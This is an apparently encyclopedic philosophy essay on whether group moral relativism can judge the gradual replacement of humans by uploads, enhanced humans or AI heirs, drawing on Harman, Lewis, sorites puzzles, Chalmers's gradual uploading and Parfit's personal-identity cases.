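# Moral relativism and the vague boundary of "us" when humans are gradually succeeded by uploads, enhanced humans and AI

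## What is group relativism, and why does it need a definite group?

Moral relativism is a family of views in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to some standard, and that standards differ. For group relativists, the standard is a community's, so "polygamy is wrong" can be true relative to one society and false relative to another. They usually assume that everyone knows which community a speaker means. That is harder to assume if humans one day give way, through many small changes, to successors who might be people with altered bodies and brains, uploads (minds that run on computers, copied or converted from human brains), artificial intelligences, or mixtures of these. To judge whether such a gradual succession would be wrong, a group relativist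 has to consult the standards of a group, but the succession changes who belongs to that group.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), Herodotus and Protagoras appeared to endorse some form of moral relativism, but moral philosophers did not generally feel obliged to defend a position on it before the twentieth century. The main push came from anthropology, above all from Franz Boas and his students, and in 1947 the American Anthropological Association declared that moral values are relative to cultures. In LibreTexts' edition of *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, J. David Velleman, a present-day defender, offers two observations rather than an argument for relativism: people live and have lived by incompatible moral norms, and nobody has shown that any one set of norms is universally valid.

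### An example and a schema

Suppose a woman moves her ailing father into a care home. In the village where she grew up, children nurse their parents themselves, and the villagers regard anything else as abandonment. In the city where she now works, people think a good care home is a decent choice. A group relativist holds that "she did wrong" is true relative to the village and false relative to the city, and that there is no further fact about whether she really did wrong.

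The relativist thinks that no shared principle need underlie what is right in the village and what is right in the city. This is a stronger claim than that the two places have different opinions, or that different circumstances call for different acts, both of which anyone can accept. The philosopher Gilbert Harman illustrates the second point with driving. One ought to drive on the left in England and on the right in France, yet a single principle covers both countries, namely that one should drive on the side that law and custom designate.

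The view fits into a schema:

> "X is wrong" is true relative to group G if and only if G's standards forbid X.

With the replacement of humans in the place of X, it reads: "replacing humans is wrong" is true relative to G if and only if G's standards forbid replacing humans. G is the reference group, the group whose standards settle whether the claim is true. (It may be the group of the speaker, of the agent or of someone who assesses the claim afterwards; relativists differ on this.)

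The schema gives no answer until someone fills in G, so a group relativist can't say whether replacing humans is wrong without first settling who "we" are. A moral objectivist, who thinks moral claims are true or false for everyone, can be thoroughly confused about that and still maintain that replacing humans is wrong.

### Harman's three kinds of relativism

The word "relativism" covers several claims, and groups play a different role in each. Harman's *What is Moral Relativism?* (1978) distinguishes three.

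Normative moral relativism, as Harman formulates it, holds that two agents, A and B, can meet four conditions: A is subject to some moral demand D; B is not subject to D; B is subject to some moral demands; and no more basic demand on both of them explains, given their situations, why D applies only to A. The third condition excludes beings who are subject to no moral demands at all, as may be true of infants, because a non-relativist can accept that such beings exist.

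Harman considers an objection to this claim. If D applies to A and not to B, the difference can hardly be arbitrary, so A must have some characteristic, F, that B lacks. But then a general principle, "those who are F are subject to D", seems to apply to both, which is what the relativist denied. Harman thinks the objection fails and that the relativist's view is coherent and true. One reply is that the principle describes how beings come under a demand and is not a further demand on them. Even so, the relativist must accept that some characteristic separates A from B. For a group relativist that characteristic is membership, so if it is unclear whether B is a member, it is equally unclear whether B is subject to D.

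Moral judgment relativism, the second kind, is the view that the meaning of a moral judgment includes an unspoken reference to a person, a group or a set of standards. Harman compares it with "George is tall". George may be tall for a man but not for a basketball player, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall without some such comparison. In the same way, "she did wrong" would be short for "she did wrong by the standards of the village", or of whichever group the speaker has in mind.

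The standard worry about this kind of relativism, which Harman credits to the philosopher Charles Stevenson, is that it implies people don't disagree when they really do. If a villager means "wrong by village standards" and a city-dweller means "not wrong by city standards", both can be right and they have nothing to argue about, although they think they do. The same worry applies to succession. Suppose a human calls the replacement of humans wrong and a successor calls it permissible. If they belong to the same group, they disagree about what its standards forbid, but otherwise they may be talking past each other. So when the group's boundary is unclear, it can also be unclear whether they disagree at all.

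The third kind, meta-ethical relativism, is about correctness: conflicting judgments about one and the same case can both be right. Harman insists that the judgments must really conflict, that neither may rest on a factual mistake or bad reasoning, and that each must be fully correct for the person who makes it and incorrect for the other. The obvious objection is that to call a judgment right is to endorse it, so that a relativist who calls both right contradicts himself. A relativist who follows the schema answers that "true" was never complete by itself. The villager's judgment is true relative to the village and the city-dweller's is true relative to the city, which is no more contradictory than George's being tall in one comparison and not in another. (This answer leans on the second kind of relativism and so inherits Stevenson's worry about it.)

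A person can hold one of these views without the others. Harman gives the example of an existentialist who thinks that each person is subject only to the principles they accept, but denies that two conflicting judgments about the same agent can both be correct. Harman is inclined to accept all three views. The schema is a thesis about truth, so it is closest to the meta-ethical kind.

### Lewis's question: who are "we"?

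Most definitions of relativism mention "a group" or "a society" without saying who belongs to it. The philosopher David Lewis raised that question about his own definition of value. In *Dispositional theories of value*, an essay first written for a 1989 symposium, Lewis (1999) proposed that something of the right category is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. One of the five questions he listed about this definition is "Who are 'we'?" The other four concern the attitude of valuing, the category of things, the ideal conditions, and whether the two sides of the definition match as a matter of necessity.

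Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains the terms in Lewis's definition of value. To value a thing is to desire to desire it. A smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't desires them without valuing them. The ideal conditions are those of imaginative acquaintance, in which the person has vividly imagined what the thing would be like. On Nolan's account, the scope of "we" may depend on how widely people share the relevant dispositions. If everyone would desire to desire the same things under ideal conditions, "we" can include everyone. If people diverge, "we" includes fewer people, and in the extreme case only the person who is speaking about what is valuable.

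This answer is elastic because it uses agreement in dispositions to help pick out the population, instead of first picking one out by birth, territory or species and then asking what it values. Applied to succession, a successor whose dispositions matched ours could be part of "we" whatever its body was made of, while a human neighbour with very different dispositions might not be.

Two difficulties follow. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls the first a problem about nonconvergence. If we are not all disposed alike, a theory that requires a common response risks implying that nothing is a value, and a theory that allows each sub-group its own response risks fragmenting value. The second difficulty concerns people who do not share the response. Smith (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, considers etiquette, where people can legitimately say "He isn't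 one of us". Smith suggests that people who care about etiquette avoid and ignore those who don't, more than they think them mistaken. He thinks morality is different, because to disapprove of someone morally is to suppose that he has gone wrong. If a relativist lets "we" contract to those who already agree, moral dissent becomes something like bad manners, and dissenters leave the group without having made any error. That seems to me a real problem, and it gets worse the more freely "we" can contract.

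Lewis's theory also covers less than the schema does. Nolan reads the essay as an account of values in general, including moral values, with no similar account of duties and obligations. Lewis's definition therefore applies directly to "Human survival is a value", but "Replacing humans is wrong" needs an extra step from what we would value to what our standards forbid.

### Too many groups

Lewis's question is hard because each person belongs to several groups. The woman with the ailing father belongs to her village, her city, a family, a profession, a nation, the human species and perhaps a church. Harman gives an example of someone who judges by a group's standards without adopting them. A speaker tells another person that he ought, as a Christian, to turn the other cheek, but the speaker adds that he himself intends to hit back. He knows what Christian standards require but does not accept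 them as the standards he should follow.

A relativist needs a rule for choosing which group supplies the standards. It could be the largest group the person belongs to, the one she identifies with most strongly, or the one whose members can punish her. These rules pick different groups, and no fact about the world makes one rule authoritative. We can use a census to find out who lives in the village and a survey to find out whom the woman feels close to, but neither would show that residence or closeness is what matters. The relativist also cannot easily declare one rule correct for everybody, since that looks like an absolute standard, which relativism rejects.

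The best reply is to stop looking for an authoritative group. Her act was wrong by the village's standards and permissible by the city's, and a full list of such facts is all there is to know, just as there is nothing more to George's height than how he compares with various classes of people. I find this consistent, but it doesn't much help a woman who has to decide what to do. It also works only if each group is definite enough to have standards, and a group may not be, even when everyone agrees which group they are talking about.

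### Competing groups, divided groups and blurred edges

When several groups could be G, "we" is ambiguous. It could mean the village or the city, just as "bank" could mean a riverside or a lender. Speakers can resolve the ambiguity by saying which group they mean.

Disagreement within the group is a separate problem. Sodoma (2019), in *Moral Relativism and the Possibility of Moral Progress*, argues that discussions of relativism often assume an unrealistic picture of communities as complete and harmonious wholes, which also makes them look static and changes in their moral norms hard to understand. Real villagers disagree about care homes, so a relativist needs to explain how their differing views produce "the village's standards". The standards might be set by majority, by the word of elders, by long practice, or by what the villagers would all accept on reflection. Sodoma holds that relativists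 can work with a more complex picture of communities, and I see no reason to doubt this. But a better account of what the members think would not determine who the members are.

The remaining kind of unclarity is vagueness, which gradual succession makes pressing. Suppose everyone agrees that the village is the relevant group and that a majority of its members sets its standards. Of the 100 people who clearly belong, 52 condemn care homes and 48 accept them. Ten others moved away years ago but come back every summer and still own houses there, and all ten accept care homes. Without these ten, the village forbids care homes by 52 to 48, but with them it permits care homes by 58 to 52. The village's standard is unclear because "villager" has no precise boundary, even though everyone uses "the village" in the same sense and everyone's opinion is known.

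The summer returners are borderline cases, to which a word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. More information does not help, because their neighbours may know exactly how long each has been away and still not know what to call them.

Harman sets borderline cases aside because it would be a mistake to treat them as another form of relativism. Perhaps a certain man could be called bald or not bald with equal justification, and moral questions can be like that too, but Harman thinks there is nothing interesting in saying so. His comparison with height helps to locate the vagueness that matters for group relativism. Even after we have settled on "tall for a basketball player", it is vague how many centimetres are enough, and also who counts as a basketball player. It may be unclear, for example, whether a man who plays on alternate Sundays does. This second kind of vagueness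 is in the comparison class itself. The vague boundary of a reference group is of the same kind, and it can affect the truth of a moral claim even if the word "wrong" is perfectly precise.

### The heap

The classic illustration of vagueness is an ancient Greek puzzle about a heap of sand, from which the sorites argument takes its name (*soros* is Greek for "heap"). It runs as follows:

1. Ten thousand grains of sand, suitably piled, make a heap.
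2. For any number *n*, if *n* grains make a heap, then *n* − 1 grains make a heap.
3. Therefore one grain makes a heap.

The second premise is a tolerance principle: losing a single grain never turns a heap into something else, and a sufficiently small difference never turns a member of a group into a non-member. Both versions are hard to deny. Nobody would say that a heap stopped being a heap when one grain rolled away, or that someone who moved away from a village stopped being a villager between a Tuesday and a Wednesday.

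The conclusion follows from applying the second premise repeatedly. The first premise and one use of the second imply that 9,999 grains make a heap. Another use implies that 9,998 do, and after 9,999 uses we conclude that a single grain does. A sorites argument is any argument that repeatedly applies a tolerance principle in this way until it reaches an absurd or surprising conclusion.

Since the conclusion is false and the first premise is plainly true, the natural premise to reject is the second, which says that removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Let H(*n*) mean "*n* grains make a heap". In standard logic, rejecting the second premise is equivalent to saying that there is a number *n* for which H(*n*) is true and H(*n* − 1) is false. The puzzle is hard because accepting the premise leads to an absurd conclusion, while rejecting it implies that a single grain separates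 heaps from non-heaps, a sharp boundary that the word "heap" didn't seem to have and that nobody can find or explain.

"One of us" looks at least as tolerant as "heap". It is also more complicated, because a heap shrinks along a single scale, while a person can drift away from a community by different amounts in residence, ancestry, loyalty, habits and bodily make-up.

### Three ways to belong

Moral communities also raise a complication that the sand does not. A moral community is a group bound together by moral standards, and a being can be related to those standards in at least three ways. It can help set them, in that its attitudes or practices are among those that make the standards what they are. The standards can bind it, so that others may properly blame it for breaking them. They can also protect it, so that others must not do certain things to it.

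The three roles go together in a typical adult villager, so people rarely distinguish them, but not everyone has all three. On the view Harman mentions, infants are subject to no moral demands. They also have no part in setting any, yet most communities protect them more strictly than anyone else. Slave-holding societies punished enslaved people for theft and disobedience but gave them no say in the rules and very little protection. The long-dead villagers who began the custom of nursing parents at home helped set the village's standard, but they can no longer be bound by any custom.

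Relativist theories differ in how far they require the same people to set moral standards, be bound by them and be protected by them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harman argued that judging that someone ought to do something implies that they have motivating reasons to do it, and that people are likely to have such reasons only if they have implicitly entered into an agreement with others. The parties to the agreement then both set the standards and are bound by them, although they may agree to protect beings outside it. On Lewis's definition, "we" are the ones whose dispositions fix what is valuable, and whom we would value protecting is a separate question.

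The schema makes the truth of "replacing humans is wrong" depend on the standards of G, so the role that matters directly is setting those standards. Being protected matters only through what the standards contain. A human community could protect uploads without treating their opinions as part of its own moral outlook, or hold artificial agents to its rules without owing them anything. In either case, "are they one of us?" has no single answer, even if each role has a precise boundary. Each role can also have a vague boundary, in a different place from the others. For example, a community protects children from birth, begins to hold them responsible at some point between early childhood and the end of school, and starts to take their moral opinions seriously at some later, indefinite age.

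## How could humans gradually become uploads, enhanced humans or AI?

People in a community today have human bodies and human parents. They keep their memories and character through life, share many values, and have ties to the people who raised them. As long as these features go together, nobody needs to know which of them makes a person "one of us". Humans could slowly give way to successors by at least five routes, each of which changes some of these features and leaves others alone. Humans would probably follow several routes at once.

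### Five routes

Piecemeal replacement of the brain would end in uploading. Suppose surgeons replace a damaged patch of a woman's brain with an electronic part that sends the same signals to the surrounding tissue as the old patch did. She wakes up, recognises her children and complains about the hospital food. Over the next twenty years the surgeons replace the rest, patch by patch, until a computer runs her whole mind. Her brain is now entirely artificial, but she has the same parents as before, and if each part works as intended, her memories, opinions and friendships are what they would have been anyway. (Philosophers disagree about whether she has survived.)

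Later uploads might be less like present-day humans. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, mention the economist Robin Hanson's vision of an economy in which human-like emulations, modified and selected for the purpose, do most of the work. The first upload of a conscientious accountant might have her character. After thousands of uploads had been copied from other uploads, the latest might instead have whatever character made earlier copies profitable.

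Biological enhancement could happen over generations, with parents choosing or editing their children's genes so that each generation is slightly healthier, cleverer or longer-lived than the last. Every child would still have human ancestors and grow up in a family. As now, children would not inherit their parents' memories. The effect on values depends on what people enhance. Agar's *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* distinguishes enhancing moral dispositions, such as empathy or cooperativeness, from enhancing moral status, which would entitle a being to better treatment than before. Enhancing dispositions could change a community's standards, while enhancing status affects whom those standards ought to protect.

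Agar argues that beings with a higher moral status than persons are possible, and that it would be wrong to create them. If personhood is a strong threshold, no improvement beyond it changes a being's status. If it is a weak threshold, moderate improvements make no difference but larger ones might. Agar compares a weak threshold to a language school that puts students of rather different abilities in the same intermediate class, but would separate them if the difference were big enough. With a weak threshold, a family line could acquire a new moral status over many generations even if no generation improved more than moderately on its parents.

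A human-AI hybrid keeps a living brain but hands over some remembering, planning and deciding to an AI system, through an implant or an ordinary device. The AI system brings its own knowledge and dispositions, whereas the electronic patches in the uploading story copy brain tissue. A hybrid's values can therefore shift without anyone directly altering the brain. For example, a man who lets a system weigh whether his father should move to a care home may form an opinion he would not have reached alone.

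Value drift can happen without technology. Many societies that once accepted slavery now condemn it, although their members have the same kind of body as their ancestors and an unbroken line of descent from them. Values would also drift along the other routes, because those take a long time.

Finally, people could raise AI systems as their heirs. The roboticist Hans Moravec called such successors "mind children" in the title of a 1988 book. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on a 2024 paper by Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, credits Moravec and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky with the idea that it could be desirable, under certain conditions, to replace humans with artificial successors. Lavazza and Vilaça want such successors only in case a pandemic or runaway climate change kills everyone. In a gradual version, people would raise AI systems alongside their children, and later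 instead of having children. They would teach the AI systems language and manners and leave them their houses and institutions. These heirs would have no biological ancestors, but they might have our values, and the people who raised them might love them.

| Route | Body | Ancestry | Memory and character | Values | Social ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecemeal replacement and uploading | Becomes artificial | Human for the first uploads | Stay, if the parts work | Stay at first | Stay |
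| Biological enhancement | Altered but living | Human | New in each generation, as now | May shift, sometimes by design | Stay |
| Human-AI hybrids | Living, with artificial additions | Human | Partly move into the AI system | May shift | Stay, with new ties to AI |
| Value drift | Unchanged | Human | New in each generation, as now | Change | Stay |
| AI heirs | Artificial from the start | No biological ancestors | Learned from humans | May stay, through upbringing | New, possibly close |

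### How far the technologies have come

Uploading requires whole brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines an emulation as a model that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A simulation only has to match the outputs. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. Similarly, an AI successor that learned from human records might have opinions that resemble humanity's but come from different causes.

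Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain researchers have mapped down to its synapses (the connections between neurons) is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Researchers have identified roughly 16,000 cells in it and fully checked 104 neurons. No team has recorded the activity of more than 90% of any animal's individual neurons at once.

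The brains of small animals are easier to emulate. In September 2026 researchers published a map of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons, and Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that they next want to map small fish. People soon posted videos of simulated fly brains playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that nobody had uploaded a fly. The map records how many connections run between neurons, but it leaves out how strong and how fast each connection is, and the neurons' electrical properties. The company Eon Systems had already claimed in March 2026 to have connected a complete fruit fly brain emulation to a virtual body, and it plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon published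 the code for its brain model but not for the connection to the body, which was the new part.

A human brain has around 86 billion neurons. Mapping all of its synapses is far beyond what is technically and economically feasible at present, according to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain*. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, written by one of the people behind the 2025 report, finds it plausible that today's readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, in decades rather than years, partly because costs are falling. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that human proofreading alone would cost $7–21 billion for a map of a mouse brain, whereas the essay describes a path to the whole map for about $100 million. The $100 million figure is a forecast by someone who works in the field, and it covers only the wiring, which is one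 part of what an emulation needs.

These methods also don't replace a brain patch by patch. To map a brain in this detail, researchers have to preserve it after death and cut it into extremely thin slices, so the upload would be a copy of someone who had already died. A population could still change gradually if a few more people each year arranged to have their brains scanned, but no individual would pass through the intermediate stages.

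Brain-computer interfaces have reached human patients, but they do less than the hybrid route requires. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports Neuralink's announcement that US regulators have approved a pivotal trial of its implant, a late-stage study whose results could support an application to sell the device. The implant is still experimental, and the company has worked with more than 30 participants so far. It turns activity in the brain areas that control the hands and arms into commands for a computer. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, which compiles the company's own statements, gives typing speeds of up to 40 words a minute. The implant is a great help to a paralysed person, but it does none of her thinking, so someone who asks a chatbot for advice on a phone is arguably further along the hybrid route.

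Forecasts about artificial minds are much less certain. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in early 2025 about "digital minds", defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that someone creates one by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The experts considered brain simulations the most likely kind of system to be capable of experience in principle, but expected machine-learning systems to be the first to have it. If they are right, AI successors could arrive well before uploads. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

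In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) counts AI systems with observable traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and flexible intelligence, whether or not they are conscious. On this looser definition, there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, although the plausible range covers several orders of magnitude. Shiller expects most of them to be virtual friends, personal secretaries and game characters. People may therefore form ties with artificial minds long before anyone thinks of raising one as an heir.

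### If only emulations remain

Critch and Krueger wrote their report about how AI could lead to human extinction, rather than vaguer kinds of catastrophe, because extinction is relatively concrete and people can easily agree that it matters. But they concede that it may become unclear what counts as a human being. For example, Moravec describes people who replace themselves with digital emulations of their own minds. If no biological humans remain but the emulations keep running, it is hard to say whether humanity is extinct.

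They leave the question open because they suspect that the answer makes little difference to most present work on preventing extinction, though they add that it could become important later. This is reasonable for engineers, who can try to prevent a catastrophe without deciding every odd case. A group relativist can't postpone the question as easily, because if a community's standards forbid letting humans be replaced, the answer determines whether anyone has broken them and may also determine whether the community still exists.

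*AI Successors Worth Creating?* suggests a partial answer by distinguishing "benign" extinction, in which humanity disappears but its individual members live on in another form, from "malignant" extinction, in which they do not. The distinction helps only if an upload is the same individual as the human it came from, and it applies only to the first uploads. Emulations that begin on a computer were never human individuals, so they cannot be survivors of humanity in that sense.

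Critch and Krueger describe a form of extinction that humans could prevent at every point but never do. They set it aside to focus on extinction that nobody can stop. Gradual succession could easily take the preventable form, since each generation might be free to stop it but see no reason to.

### A chain of 101 cohorts

A hypothetical example makes it easier to ask where "we" would end. Imagine 101 cohorts of equal size, numbered from 0 to 100, with present humans as cohort 0. In cohort *k*, artificial parts do *k*% of each member's thinking, so they do half of it in cohort 50 and all of it in cohort 100. Each cohort raises the next, teaches it to speak and tells it the family stories. Neighbouring cohorts live side by side and can barely tell each other apart, but cohort 0 dies out long before cohort 100 appears.

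Moral opinion also changes from cohort to cohort. Suppose that 90% of cohort 0 (a made-up figure) supports rule N, "do not let humans be replaced", and that support falls by one percentage point with each cohort until it reaches zero in cohort 90 and stays there. If the majority within each cohort sets that cohort's standards, rule N is among the standards of cohorts 0 to 39. Cohort 40 is evenly split, and from cohort 41 onwards only a minority supports the rule, until no one does.

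Real change would be less regular than the chain, which has small, equal steps because they make a boundary hardest to find. Nobody knows how to measure what share of a person's thinking an artificial part does, and a popular new device might raise that share from 5% to 30% across a population within a decade. Getting from cohort 0 to cohort 100 would take 2,500 years if a new cohort appeared every 25 years, but only a century if one appeared every year.

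In the main chain, bodies and values change together, so it can be hard to tell which change makes a late cohort seem foreign. Two variants separate these changes. In one, every cohort has an ordinary human brain and only support for rule N falls. In the other, artificial parts replace biological ones as in the main chain, but support for the rule stays at 90%.

| Cohort | Main chain | Only values change | Only bodies change |
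|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% artificial, 90% support N | 0% artificial, 90% support N | 0% artificial, 90% support N |
| 40 | 40% artificial, 50% support N | 0% artificial, 50% support N | 40% artificial, 90% support N |
| 90 | 90% artificial, 0% support N | 0% artificial, 0% support N | 90% artificial, 90% support N |
| 100 | 100% artificial, 0% support N | 0% artificial, 0% support N | 100% artificial, 90% support N |

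When only values change, rule N loses all its support, but nobody has broken it, because the members of cohort 100 are as human as we are. When only bodies change, the population becomes fully artificial, and 90% of it supports a rule against replacing humans. If these supporters count themselves as human, they can believe that their ancestors kept the rule. If not, they have to conclude that they exist because their ancestors broke it.

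## Can a series of small steps prove that the last successors are still us?

It would be odd to say that the members of cohort 37 belong to our community and that their neighbours in cohort 38, whom they taught to speak, do not. Repeated often enough, this thought becomes an argument about the whole chain:

1. Cohort 0 is us.
2. For every number *k* from 0 to 99, if cohort *k* is us, then cohort *k* + 1 is us.
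3. Therefore cohort 100 is us.

Here, "is us" means that the cohort's members belong to the same community as present humans. We can call this the inheritance argument, because membership would pass from each cohort to the next. The second premise applies the tolerance principle to neighbouring cohorts. The argument is valid, and nobody would dispute the first premise.

The same steps can be taken backwards:

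1. Cohort 100 is not us.
2. For every number *k* from 0 to 99, if cohort *k* + 1 is not us, then cohort *k* is not us.
3. Therefore cohort 0 is not us.

This conclusion is absurd, since cohort 0 consists of present humans. But the second premise is logically equivalent to the second premise of the inheritance argument, just as "if it is raining, the street is wet" is equivalent to "if the street is not wet, it is not raining". Anyone who accepts one has to accept the other. The tolerance principle implies only that both ends of the chain are us or neither is, so it can't establish by itself that the last successors have inherited anything.

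A believer in inheritance will reply that the two arguments are not equally good, because it is certain that cohort 0 is us and an open question whether cohort 100 is, so we should reason from cohort 0. But the argument about the heap also starts from something certain, and its conclusion is still false. Human ancestry provides a real example. "The mother of a human being is a human being" seems as safe as any tolerance principle, but if it were always true, every mother in our line would be human, including the fish that lived about 400 million years ago.

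We know independently that one grain isn't a heap and that a fish isn't a human being, but we have no such knowledge about cohort 100, so neither comparison shows that cohort 100 is not us. They do show that a believer in inheritance needs some reason to accept the tolerance principle for membership, beyond the fact that each step looks small. Philosophers have worked hardest on such reasons when discussing persons.

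### Dave's hundred months

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, an essay taken from a longer paper of 2010, imagines a man called Dave who uploads gradually. Each month surgeons replace 1% of his brain with a silicon circuit that does exactly what the old tissue did. Let Dave-*n* be the resulting being after *n* months. The argument then runs:

1. For every *n* below 100, Dave-(*n* + 1) is the same person as Dave-*n*.
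2. If this holds for every *n* below 100, Dave-100 is the same person as Dave.
3. Therefore Dave-100 is the same person as Dave.

The surgeons finish in 100 months only if they replace 1% of the original brain each month. If they instead replaced 1% of the remaining living tissue each month, about 37% of the brain would still be alive after 100 months (0.99^100 ≈ 0.366). With a fixed 1%, however, each step replaces a larger share of the living tissue that is left. Month 99 replaces half of it and month 100 replaces all of it. Someone who thinks that a person needs at least some living brain could therefore object that the last step is not small, because it removes all the remaining living tissue. The same objection applies to the chain, where living tissue still does 1% of the thinking in cohort 99 and none in cohort 100.

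Chalmers would answer by making the steps smaller. One per cent of a human brain is roughly 860 million neurons, but the surgeons could replace one neuron at a time. Anyone who rejects the first premise has to hold that replacing a single neuron can kill a person. On that view, people might also be dying without anyone noticing, because neurons die every day. The second premise depends on the transitivity of identity, the principle that if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*.

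Chalmers acknowledges that this is a sorites argument, and that a critic could say that survival comes in degrees or is sometimes indeterminate, a view he finds counterintuitive. He also questions whether the operations slowly kill Dave, since by the same reasoning the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains would slowly kill us too.

To strengthen his case, Chalmers supposes that Dave stays conscious during the whole process. Chalmers argues that replacing a few neurons does not interrupt consciousness from one moment to the next, so consciousness is continuous throughout. It therefore forms a single stream, which means the original person survives. This is a better argument than an appeal to small steps, because it identifies something that is supposed to last from beginning to end. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people could survive gradual uploading, but much less sure that they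 could survive having the brain destroyed and replaced all at once.

The chain has no counterpart to Dave's stream of consciousness, since every cohort consists of new people. Replacing Dave's parts also doesn't affect his opinions, while support for rule N, the rule against replacing humans, disappears along the main chain. Even if Chalmers is right about Dave, the closest parallel to Dave's case is the variant of the chain in which only bodies change.

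### Turning into Greta Garbo

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, considers a series of possible operations that change mind and body together. In this Combined Spectrum, scientists have a record of every cell in Greta Garbo's body when she was 30. They could replace a few of Parfit's cells with cells more like hers, and he would wake up with a few apparent memories of her life and a new enjoyment of acting. They could replace half his cells, or nearly all of them. At the far end, they would destroy his brain and body and build a perfect replica of Garbo from new matter. The scientists would perform only one of these operations, and each differs very little from the next.

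Parfit had already discussed a spectrum in which only the mind changes and another in which only the body does. He thought the least implausible response to both was that the resulting person would be him in every case. He could not say that here, because the replica of Garbo has no connection with him. One alternative is that the spectrum contains a sharp borderline, where a few more cells and one more psychological change decide whether he survives or dies. Nobody could discover where it was. Asking the patients would not help, because a person can be wrong about who he is.

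Parfit prefers the other view, that in the middle of the spectrum the question "Will that person be me?" has no answer. He calls it an empty question, because someone who knew which cells, memories and traits would remain would already know everything there is to know.

The Combined Spectrum is a more serious threat to the inheritance argument than the heap, because it concerns people and nobody disputes that the person at the far end is not Parfit. Small differences lead from Parfit to that person, so they do not guarantee that the first and last in a series are the same person. The main chain is more like the Combined Spectrum than like Dave's operations, because bodies and moral opinions change together.

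However, at the far end of the Combined Spectrum the scientists destroy Parfit's body before they build the replica, whereas each cohort in the chain grows up among members of the one before. Parfit treats these cases differently. He thinks that a body whose matter is replaced bit by bit while it keeps working is still the same body, just as a wooden ship that floats in harbour for fifty years while its owners replace every plank is still the same ship. The chain therefore has a kind of continuity that the far end of the spectrum lacks.

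### Connectedness and continuity

Parfit distinguishes two relations that are easy to confuse. The first, psychological connectedness, consists of direct links between a person at one time and a person at another. For example, a woman may remember yesterday's lunch, carry out a plan she made last week and still hold a belief she held as a student. There may be thousands of such links or only one, so connectedness comes in degrees. Parfit calls it strong if the number of links over a day is at least half the number over a day in the lives of nearly all actual people.

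Strong connectedness is not transitive. In an example from the philosopher Thomas Reid, a general remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer. The young officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten the flogging.

Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A general can be continuous with the boy he once was even if few direct links between them remain. Continuity is transitive, because two chains joined end to end make a longer chain. Since identity is also transitive, Parfit argues that a psychological account of identity must rely on continuity rather than connectedness. Yet he considers connectedness more important, both in theory and in practice.

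One of his imaginary cases comes close to gradual succession. He describes people who reproduce by dividing, as amoebae do. Eve divides into two people who start life with her memories, plans and character. They divide in turn, and the fiftieth person in the family tree is Quinquagesima. Each person can recall most of her immediate predecessor's life, but over many divisions memories fade, new ambitions replace old ones and characters change. Quinquagesima is psychologically continuous with Eve, but there may be no distinctive direct connection between them. Her relatives share what she has inherited from Eve, such as the knowledge that their people reproduce by division.

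Cohorts don't have memories the way Eve does, but both relations have simple counterparts in the chain. We can call two cohorts closely connected if the artificial share of their thinking differs by no more than 10 percentage points (the figure is arbitrary). Cohort 0 is then closely connected to cohort 10, and cohort 10 to cohort 20, but cohort 0 is not closely connected to cohort 20. We can call two cohorts continuous if a series of closely connected cohorts links them. Cohort 0 is continuous with all 100 later cohorts, although it is closely connected only to the first ten.

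These definitions help explain why the inheritance argument is tempting. If "us" means "continuous with cohort 0", the second premise is true by definition, and the conclusion, that cohort 100 is continuous with cohort 0, is true and unparadoxical. If "us" means "closely connected to cohort 0", the second premise is false, because cohort 10 is closely connected to cohort 0 and cohort 11 is not. Ordinary talk about "us" doesn't settle which meaning is right, because the two relations have never differed much among present humans.

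### Is slow replacement special?

In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) argue against the view, held by many people who think about uploading, that slow replacement would preserve a person but scanning the brain and building a copy would not. If that view is right, gradualness itself matters, which might help the believer in inheritance. Wiley and Koene suppose that both procedures destroy the living brain, work perfectly and produce artificial brains that are identical down to the last atom. They then compare each procedure with a third, in which artificial neurons settle beside the living ones, learn what they do and replace them all instantly at the flip of a switch.

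Scan-and-copy differs from instantaneous replacement in distance, since the new brain may be across the room. But Wiley and Koene point out that even a replacement "in place" moves each neuron's function by roughly 10 to 100 microns. Across 86 billion neurons, that totals 860 to 8,600 kilometres, so it is hard to see why a few more metres should be fatal.

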